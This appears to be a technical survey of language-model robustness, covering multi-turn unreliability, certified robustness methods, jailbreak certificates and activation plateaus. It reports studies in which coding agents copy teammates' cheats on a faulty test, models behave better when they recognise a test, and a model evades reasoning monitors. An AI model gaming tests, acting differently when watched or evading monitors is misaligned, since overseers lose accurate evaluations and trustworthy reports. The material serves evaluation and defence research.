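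The researchers ran each instruction repeatedly and divided the loss in multi-turn performance into two parts. Aptitude, a model's score in its best tenth of runs, fell by about 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the best and worst tenths, more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details in an early turn, proposed a solution and then relied on it after the user had supplied the real details. Lowering the temperature to zero made single-turn replies much more consistent but helped far less over several turns, so temperature and the number of turns also interact. A small early difference changes the first guess, and later turns build on it. The users were simulated and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

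### Other agents' behaviour

Other agents' earlier actions can also be an operating condition. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents working alone broke the rule in 7% of cases. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna with the same weights.

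The record changed two things at once, since it supplied working code and indicated that the system approved of it. Vaid separated them over 17 experiments with 20,111 agents:

- A sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, with no teammate's code in view. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.
- Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.
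- After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated.

Apparent permission therefore matters a good deal, but the code itself seems to matter too. The effect on later work was larger within one conversation than when fresh agents received only notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. For the fresh agents, the figures were 39% and 32%.

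The experiments also show why the choice of scale matters when measuring interactions. After a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, and 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid concludes that warnings largely fail after acceptance, but the warning cut the odds of cheating about sevenfold in that condition. Most agents still cheated because the rate had started close to 100%.

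The result depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on it 200 times. Claude Code neither copied nor removed the cheat in any run. Mawer attributes the difference from Vaid's headline figure to acceptance rules, but the choice of model could explain it equally well. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so neither result shows that Claude models resist in general.

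Cheating has also spread outside such controlled set-ups. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving theorems on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents searching the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. It is less clear how strongly exposure drives such cases. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents in a separate incident would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's random assignment avoids that problem, but only for programming tasks with a faulty test.

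### Tests that a model recognises

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test has a separate regime for testing. Suppose it recognises a share q of test runs, and fails at rate a in those and rate b in the rest. The measured failure rate is

qa + (1 − q)b.

With q = 50%, a = 0 and b = 5%, a test finds failures in 2.5% of runs. If a newer version recognises 80% of the runs as tests, and a and b stay the same, the figure drops to 1%. Both versions still fail about 5% of the time in ordinary use, where they would rarely suspect a test.

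Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Written suspicions are only a rough measure of q, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI had already cautioned, in a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

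To test whether a model's stability depends on suspecting that it is being tested, the tester can write each scenario in a realistic and an obviously artificial version, apply the same fixed perturbations to both and compare the failure rates. This is more reliable than comparing runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't, because the former may contain stranger scenarios. If the failure rates are similar, recognising the test may not matter much, or the realistic version may not have been convincing enough.

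Safeguards outside the model can similarly hide a difference. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, using requests for help evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full production safeguards refused, but an early version without the external biological classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier models. Testing only with production safeguards would have missed this problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

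### Finding where a regime ends

When a condition has many values, a tester can step through them and look for a jump in the model's behaviour. Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method physicists use to find abrupt changes such as melting. They varied a setting, such as the sampling temperature or a number in the prompt, and measured how much the output distributions on either side of each value differed. A peak in this difference marks a possible boundary. The tester does not need to know in advance which feature of the output will change.

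One suitable distance is the total variation, ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over possible outputs y. If the only outputs are refusal and compliance, it equals the difference in the refusal rate. For example:

| Context length (tokens) | Refusal rate | Distance from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | – |
| 2,000 | 97% | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 95% | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 60% | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 55% | 0.05 |

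The peak places the boundary between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and a finer scan of that interval could narrow it down.

A scan of this kind misses slow drift. Twenty steps that each lower the refusal rate by 2 points produce no peak, even though the rate falls by 40 points in total, so the tester should also compare every setting with the original one. An increase in rare failures is also easy to miss, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase in harm but a distance of only 0.0099. A change of style can produce a large peak without affecting safety. A scan along one setting finds the boundary only for the fixed values of the other settings.

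Another approach asks how far the data must shift before performance falls to a stated level. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow two kinds of shift. The questions can change in wording, and some questions can become more common than others. A question with new wording x′ and relative weight w costs

θ₁ · w · d(x, x′) + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1),

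where d is a distance between the two wordings and θ₁ and θ₂ set the price of each kind of shift. The weights must average 1. The stability score for an error rate r is the smallest average cost of a shift that raises the weighted error rate to at least r, so a higher score means a more stable model.

To find damaging rewordings, Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, repeatedly rephrased each question, and GPT-4 checked that the meaning stayed the same and judged the replies. The test covered 330 forbidden questions and 1,000 ordinary ones. On the forbidden questions, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Vicuna-13B (84.2%) than against ChatGLM2-6B (86.4%). Yet Vicuna-13B had the lower stability score for error rates between 10% and 20%, because smaller changes were enough to produce those error rates.

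The score has a blind spot when it prices only changes in how common questions are and marks each reply right or wrong. It then reduces to

θ₂ · ( r log(r/e) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − e)) ),

where e is the model's original error rate. Two models with 5% errors get the same score, even if one errs at random and the other fails on every medical question. If medical questions became twice as common, only the second model's error rate would double. A tester who wants to catch this has to shift the shares of whole topics instead of single questions.

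The printed definition of d may also contain an error. It multiplies the cosine similarity of the two wordings by the ratio of their lengths. Cosine similarity is highest for sentences that mean nearly the same thing, so d would be larger for a close paraphrase than for a distant one. Liu and colleagues describe d as a penalty on changes of meaning, so they probably intended one minus the similarity.

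Even with that correction, the search covers only the rewordings that the assisting model writes. It may miss a smaller damaging one, so the score can overstate the distance to failure. The method also keeps the running conditions fixed, but the smallest damaging shift may be much larger for a 16-bit model in a single turn than for its 4-bit copy in a long conversation.

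## Worst-case inputs and proofs of stability

A worst-case claim fails if a single permitted perturbation breaks it, however rare that perturbation is. Testers can't try every perturbation, but they can find upper and lower bounds on the radius of the stable region. A search for damaging perturbations can give an upper bound. If it finds one of length 0.8, the radius is less than 0.8. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to some length changes the output, gives a lower bound. If a certificate covers lengths up to 0.5, the radius is between 0.5 and 0.8.

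### Why a failed search proves nothing

A search may find no damaging perturbation because there is none or because the search is too weak. Many searches follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a developer rounds every input to a coarse grid before passing it to the model, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and these searches fail, even if a damaging perturbation is as close as before. A search that accounts for the rounding may still find it.

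Papers on image classifiers have repeatedly overstated robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes a re-evaluation of more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks. In most cases, the original papers had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. Adversarial training trains a model on the most damaging perturbations that an attack can find. It also gives no guarantee of robustness, because the attack finds only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

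A complete verifier either proves that no perturbation of a given size changes the output or returns one that does. This problem is NP-complete for standard networks, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. Practical certificates therefore give a radius that is guaranteed to be safe but may be much smaller than the largest safe radius.

A certified output can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

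### Randomised smoothing

The most widely applicable certificate comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any classifier f and builds a new one, g, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ),

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate.

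Suppose f assigns a share p of the noisy copies to class A, with p above one half, and an attacker then moves x by δ. The proof finds the lowest share that class A could still have, given only that the share was p before the move:

1. The noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud as before, shifted by δ.
2. The classifier that loses most from this shift makes all its errors as far as possible in the direction of δ. Its boundary is therefore a flat plane at right angles to δ.
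3. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable. For a share p of the copies to fall on the near side, the plane must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
4. The attacker's move brings x closer to the plane by ‖δ‖, so the share falls to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This share stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖ < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

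Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so g gives the same answer everywhere within R.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 would leave at least 87% of the votes with class A. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the boundary could be flat, as in step 2.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f. f can still be wrong at x, or at a point 0.01 away, because a single point has no effect on the vote. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which requires many runs per answer.

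The noise is far larger than the perturbations covered by the guarantee. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97. Stability under 99% of random perturbations of that length guarantees stability under worst-case perturbations only up to length 0.58, mainly because of the √d factor derived earlier for a linear score.

A tester has to estimate p by sampling and use its Clopper–Pearson lower limit. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image at 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Even when all the copies agree, the limit caps R at 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. With 1,000 copies the cap is 0.62. Their results on ImageNet were:

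| Certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A perturbation of length 1 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels.

Answering without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can use a perturbation slightly shorter than R to push the vote close to a tie, and the system then often gives no answer even though the correct class still leads.

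### Certificates without sampling

A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs no votes. If its vector of class scores has constant L, the predicted class can't change within

(top score − second score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 accounts for the top score falling while the second rises. Brau and colleagues stress that this certificate requires only one run of the model and applies to the model itself. The certificate is useful only if L is small and the two scores are far apart, so researchers build networks whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and train them to separate the scores.

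*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, one model classified 57.0% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. Another, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. Randomised smoothing had reached 37% at the same radius seven years earlier. At larger radii, certified accuracy is still considerably lower when the guarantee holds with certainty than when it holds with 99.9% confidence.

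### Why text is harder

Words are discrete, so a distance such as 0.58 has no direct meaning for them. A tester could add noise to embeddings instead, but replacing a single word usually moves the embedding so far that a small certified radius may not cover even one replacement. Most text certificates therefore count edits, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" is one edit and can reverse a request, while a paraphrase with the same meaning may change every word. A certificate for two edits can require the same answer where the answer should change, and it leaves out most of the rewordings that users and attackers would try.

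Standard attention also has no global Lipschitz constant, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. A simplified case shows why. Take three tokens with one-dimensional vectors 0, m and −m, and let the attention score of a pair be their product. The token at 0 has a score of zero with all three, so it attends to them equally and its output is their average, which is zero. If that token moves to a small positive value h, it attends more to m than to −m, and its output becomes about (2m² + 1)h/3. The output change is about 67 times h for m = 10 and 6,667 times h for m = 100, so no single constant bounds the amplification for every m.

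Most transformers rescale each token's vector before attention, which bounds m. But Brau and colleagues point out that this rescaling can amplify a disturbance enormously when the numbers in a vector are nearly equal. Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention based on the distance between vectors, which does have a constant, but their bound grows with the length of the text.

Long replies are also harder to certify, because a classifier's certificate guarantees that a label stays the same, and a long reply has no single label. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that smoothing is defined for classification, not generation. Researchers can work around this by sorting replies into classes such as harmful and harmless, or by certifying a separate detector that screens prompts. The usefulness of the guarantee then depends on how accurate the sorting or the detector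 is.

### What certificates for language models cover

Several text certificates replace Gaussian noise with random deletion. Suppose a prompt has N tokens. The system repeatedly keeps k of them at random, asks a classifier whether what remains is harmful, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces R tokens, a sample that contains none of them is the same as before. The probability of drawing such a sample is

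q = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

The attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. A class with share p keeps its majority if p − (1 − q) > ½. For a prompt of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Tokens kept | Replacements certified if all votes agree | Replacements certified if 95% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

Certifying five replacements requires the classifier to recognise a harmful request from only a tenth of its tokens 95% of the time. Many requests can't be recognised from so few tokens, and a classifier that flags nearly every fragment would also flag harmless prompts.

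*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to decisions about whether a prompt is safe. It counts edits to tokens that carry meaning but not to structural tokens. The printed condition for a certificate is that the leading class is ahead by more than 1 − 2q. This must be a mistake, because it would certify a tie whenever q is above one half. The correct margin is 2 − 2q, which agrees with the condition above when there are two classes.

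*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference, certifies classifiers against word replacements. It fills the gaps in the text with synonyms, so the classifier sees whole sentences. To save time, a language model first shortens the input to its most important words, and the certified radius counts only changes to the shortened text. But an attacker edits the full text, which could change which words the language model keeps. The method also discards samples whose meaning differs from that of the largest group. This increases the leading class's share of the samples, and therefore the radius, but an edit could also change which samples are discarded, so it is unclear whether the bound still holds.

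Insertions and deletions change the length of the text, so they need a slightly different method. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each token independently with a fixed probability, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the idea to text classification. If there are two classes, the deletion probability is 90%, and one class gets 99% of the votes, the formula in *RS-Del* certifies six edits of any kind.

Certification takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) draws 1,000,000 noisy samples for each AdvBench prompt, which would come to 520 million for the full set. It certifies a detector, not the model that writes the replies. The detector's threshold is very low, so a slight drop in the estimated share of votes can shorten the certified radius by several steps. The paper calls its certified bound weak and explains that better arithmetic cannot improve it,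 because some possible model with the same vote share would perform exactly as badly as the bound allows. A stronger bound therefore has to use further facts about the real model.

Simpler classifiers can be certified with much less computation. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives Lipschitz constants for convolutional networks, with distance measured in edits. The resulting method needs one run of the model and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles, it certified 38.8% accuracy for one edit and 13.9% for two.

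Some guarantees against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, rest on assumptions about the attacker. The proof for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt and combines the replies, assumed that every attack fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. The new guarantee is more realistic for those attacks, but it is not a worst-case certificate because it does not cover a new attack that tolerates altered characters better.

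### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

The residual stream can double a transformer's Lipschitz bound at every step. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, avoid this by replacing the sum x + block(x) with a weighted average,

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of 1, so does the average, at any depth. They also rescaled attention, removed the normalisation steps and limited the size of the weight matrices after every training step.

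They then trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

| Proven Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| none (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary model also took four times as much training text. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful certificate. The model's real sensitivity is probably far lower than this bound, because its largest activation on a sample of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certificate requires a proven bound, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

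*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) proves that a class of transformers with built-in bounds on their sensitivity can approximate any function within a space of functions that obey such a bound. Limited expressive power may therefore not be the obstacle. The theorem does not establish whether training would find good models of this kind, or whether predicting language well requires functions more sensitive than the bound allows.

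### Where robustness stands in 2026

Image classifiers have a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which tests every model with the same attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 robust models with ordinary ones. For the most robust model on each benchmark, the figures were:

| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
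|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better ones. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them, and they apply to only one type of perturbation. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which accuracy against the worst attack for each model fell below random guessing.

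The accuracy that researchers can prove is much lower than the accuracy they measure in these tests. For perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best model in Bunzel's data keeps 87.3% accuracy under attack. The largest model that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.42. These figures come from different models, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the robustness of either one.

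Language models have no agreed perturbation size to put on such a leaderboard, because an attacker can rewrite the entire prompt. Their attack success rates depend on the requests, the attacks and the scorer. Chen and colleagues describe language models as easy to jailbreak when the attacker has access to the weights. Results for deployed systems can look much better. SecureBio, for example, saw only refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra with its full production safeguards, but testing a finite set of requests gives no worst-case bound. No current language model has a certificate of stability for its free-form replies under ordinary paraphrases.

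### Why the weakness persists

The √d factor explains why random tests miss the dangerous directions, but not why the smallest damaging perturbation is so small.

This is probably partly because ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training data and does not limit sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small networks, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. Both reached 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the task did not require the higher sensitivity. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

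Another explanation is that models learn patterns that are predictive but fragile, such as the slight brightness difference in Fawzi and colleagues' images of lines. A model that relies on such a pattern does well on ordinary data. It also does well under random noise, because the noise mostly averages out, but it fails against a coordinated shift.

Chen and colleagues use the overlap between embedding weights and inputs to argue that if a small change to those weights can ruin a model, some change to the input can too. But the mathematics allows any change to the input vector, and most of the resulting vectors don't correspond to text. The argument is therefore more convincing about attackers who can alter embeddings directly than about those who can only enter text.

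### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Bunzel found that robust models were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the benchmark. When only models of the same design were compared, the range was 4 to 14 points. Some theorists think robustness inherently reduces accuracy. Bunzel cites an analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that supports this view, and a reply by Pang and colleagues that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two.

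Whether a classifier can be both accurate and stable depends on how far apart the classes are. If two inputs with different correct labels are less than 2ε apart, a point halfway between them is within ε of both, so no classifier can be correct and stable to radius ε at both. If all such pairs are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest possible input is both perfectly accurate and stable to that radius. Fawzi and colleagues' quadratic classifier shows that the two goals can also be compatible in practice, at least on a toy problem. People can still label images correctly after perturbations too small to see, which suggests that stability to such perturbations does not logically require a loss of accuracy.

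Some loss of accuracy in certified models may still be unavoidable with limited data and current methods. Hu and colleagues found that larger models trained on CIFAR-10 alone became more accurate but lost certified accuracy at the larger radii. When they added synthetic images and doubled the model's size to 512 million parameters, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.7%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.14 rose from 79.2% to 81.7%. More data and larger models therefore seem to reduce the loss of accuracy, though the best ordinary model is still nearly 7 points more accurate.

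Bunzel's averages give developers a realistic estimate of the current trade-off between stability and accuracy, but they can't settle the theoretical dispute because they describe only models trained so far, including some from 2018. In text, a single edit can change the correct class, so any model that was stable under every edit would make errors.

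## Perturbing internal activations

A model's activations are continuous, unlike its input text, so researchers with access to them can shift them gradually in a chosen direction and see where the output starts to change. The output often stays nearly the same at first and then changes abruptly. The range over which it stays nearly the same is called an activation plateau.

### From one prompt's activation to another's

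Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as its last word. The small open model Qwen2-0.5B continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and record the residual stream at the last token after an early layer. Call the two vectors A and B.
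2. Compute a mixture, A + α(B − A), for a value of α between 0 and 1.
3. Run the first prompt again, put the mixture in the place of A, and let the remaining layers work on it. Researchers call this replacement activation patching.
4. Measure how much the output has changed, then repeat with other values of α.

For 50 values of α, Janiak and colleagues measured d(α), the distance between the last layer's activations with and without the replacement. They plotted d(α)/d(1), the distance as a fraction of its value at α = 1. If every step in α increased the distance by the same amount, the plot would be a straight line. For the pair above, the plot was flat, then jumped, then was flat again.

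When the two prompts differ in more than the last word, α = 1 does not reproduce the second prompt, because the earlier tokens still come from the first.

### Why length and direction need controls

Most transformers rescale a vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a layer's output depends mainly on the vector's direction. But the layer adds its output to the original vector, so that vector's length (its norm) still matters. If a perturbation makes the vector very long, the later layers' additions hardly affect it, and the results become hard to interpret. Mixing two vectors along a straight line can make the vector too short. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the mixture is 29% shorter than either, and its direction turns twice as fast as at the ends, which alone would make the curve steeper in the middle.

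Many experiments therefore keep the norm fixed and rotate the activation a by an angle θ:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u,

where u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. A rotation of 40° moves the activation by 68% of its own length.

Janiak and colleagues mixed activations along a straight line and argued that the norm would stay nearly constant in so many dimensions. This seems doubtful for unrelated prompts, because unrelated vectors in high dimensions tend to be close to perpendicular, and mixing them gives a shorter vector. But they also tested untrained models, which gave nearly straight curves, so a shorter vector can't fully explain the jump.

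The width of a plateau is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) used random activations and random directions as baselines. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space had much less effect than directions drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations, probably because the model hardly uses many of the uniformly drawn directions. Almost any direction would therefore look important when compared with uniformly drawn ones.

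### Plateaus in GPT-2 and larger models

Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed the last token's activation near the start of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities changed immediately.

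They also found that rotating towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating towards a random one, and took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to meaningful directions. Heimersheim became less confident of this result in September 2024. Lee (2024) explained that the directions were flawed because each was a target minus the original activation, so moving along it also removed part of the original. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) proposed a baseline without that subtraction. The new baseline also removed another apparent anomaly. The errors made by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe an activation as a combination of a few active features, had seemed to affect GPT-2's output far more than random changes of the same size, but they no longer looked extreme next to the better baseline. The correction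 does not affect the plateaus.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of such features. Their best version imitated how common the features were, how strongly they were active and the angles between them. Moving an activation towards one of these affected the model in almost the same way as moving it towards a real one. But the plateaus around them were less flat than those around real activations, so real activations must have some structure that the imitation missed.

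To see whether plateaus occur in other models, Janiak and colleagues tested five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. In both families, the jump was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, and this continued for longer in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The Gemma result may depend on the model version or the method, since a later study, described below, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

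A steeper jump makes the model's behaviour more stable for an activation in the middle of a stable region, but less stable for one near the edge. If the slope reaches 10, for example, a step of 5% of the distance from A to B can produce half of the total change.

Similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves in the smallest Qwen2 model. Janiak and colleagues infer that such prompts share a region. The curve alone can't establish this, because dividing by d(1) removes the size of the total change. A straight line could come from a small change within one region or a large change with no plateau.

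### How layers flatten small changes

In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks, also called MLP blocks. They repeated the mixing experiment while holding the output of one kind of component at its average over all the mixtures. The plateaus disappeared when they froze the MLP blocks this way, but stayed much the same when they froze the attention blocks. A version of the model without the usual rescaling step still had plateaus, although it had been fine-tuned from a model with that step. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), which studies newer models, also attributes the effect mainly to the MLP blocks.

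The plateaus became flatter with every layer between the mixture and the measurement. A simple formula shows how a sharp boundary can build up over many mild steps. Let x be a point's position between A (x = 0) and B (x = 1), and suppose each layer moves the point to 3x² − 2x³. A point that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.10, then 0.03, then 0.003, so three layers nearly erase the disturbance. Near the midpoint, each layer multiplies small differences by about 1.5, so two points that start very close together on either side of it are about 58 times as far apart after ten layers.

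Heimersheim and Mendel explain such behaviour as error correction. Their explanation is based on superposition, the theory that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. They assume that GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, has roughly 20,000 features, with about 100 active at a time. If the directions were random, one active feature of strength 1 would produce a false reading of about 1/√768, or 0.036, on any other feature. A hundred active features would together produce false readings of about 0.36. A model can arrange its features better than at random, but some interference remains. It would build up if every layer passed it on, which layers would prevent if they did not respond to weak readings.

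Such thresholds would also produce plateaus. A random perturbation is spread over thousands of features and changes each one only slightly, so most readings stay below their thresholds. A perturbation along a single feature should cross the threshold at a smaller size.

### Testing whether features are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested that prediction on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They obtained likely feature directions from matched sentences. For gender, they averaged the difference in activation between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated ordinary activations along one direction, another, and mixtures of the two, and measured how much rotation it took to change a late layer's activation by a set amount.

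If s₁ and s₂ are the sizes at which the plateau ends along the two pure directions, and s is the size for a mixture at angle φ between them, their model is

(s · cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s · sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1.

All sizes are sines of the rotation angle. The exponent p measures how much more sensitive the model is to the pure directions than to mixtures. If p = 2, mixtures are as effective as pure directions, because only the total size matters once each direction has been scaled by its own threshold. If p is very large, each direction has an independent threshold. When s₁ = s₂, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure perturbation to cross a threshold, which is about 41% larger when p is very large.

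For their main model, Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| How the directions were obtained | Median p | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matched sentences | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| A search for directions with a large effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The differences between unrelated texts are the most convincing control, because they differ from the first row only in having no common meaning. The result also held for the other five models and for different layers and thresholds.

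An exponent above 2 matters for the theory because, at p = 2, the sensitivity follows a quadratic formula with at most as many independent terms as the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't favour tens of thousands of features over the directions between them. The measured preference for features is only about 5%, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true figure is probably higher, since their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and tilting the directions moderately away from the features lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6. They also accept that plateaus may have a cause other than error correction, and report from preliminary work that some directions with a high p don't otherwise behave like features.

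### Basins of natural text

Finlayson and colleagues mapped the space around activations in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated each activation through a full circle with the norm fixed, sent every point through several layers and computed how fast the result moved as the angle changed. They use "basin in activation space" to mean a stretch of the circle where the speed is low, with faster stretches on both sides. The speed is low only relative to the rest of the circle, so two nearby activations don't necessarily end up closer together than they started.

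A barrier of high speed usually separated two natural activations on a circle through both. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones generally shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones in 94% to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Speed at a single activation did not distinguish natural from artificial activations, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 result that only real activations have clear plateaus. The two studies used different models, layers and measures, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

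A refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many tokens had two basins along this direction, with the tokens of a refusal in one and those of a compliant reply in the other. Moving only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse to answer, and later tokens also tended to lie in that basin.

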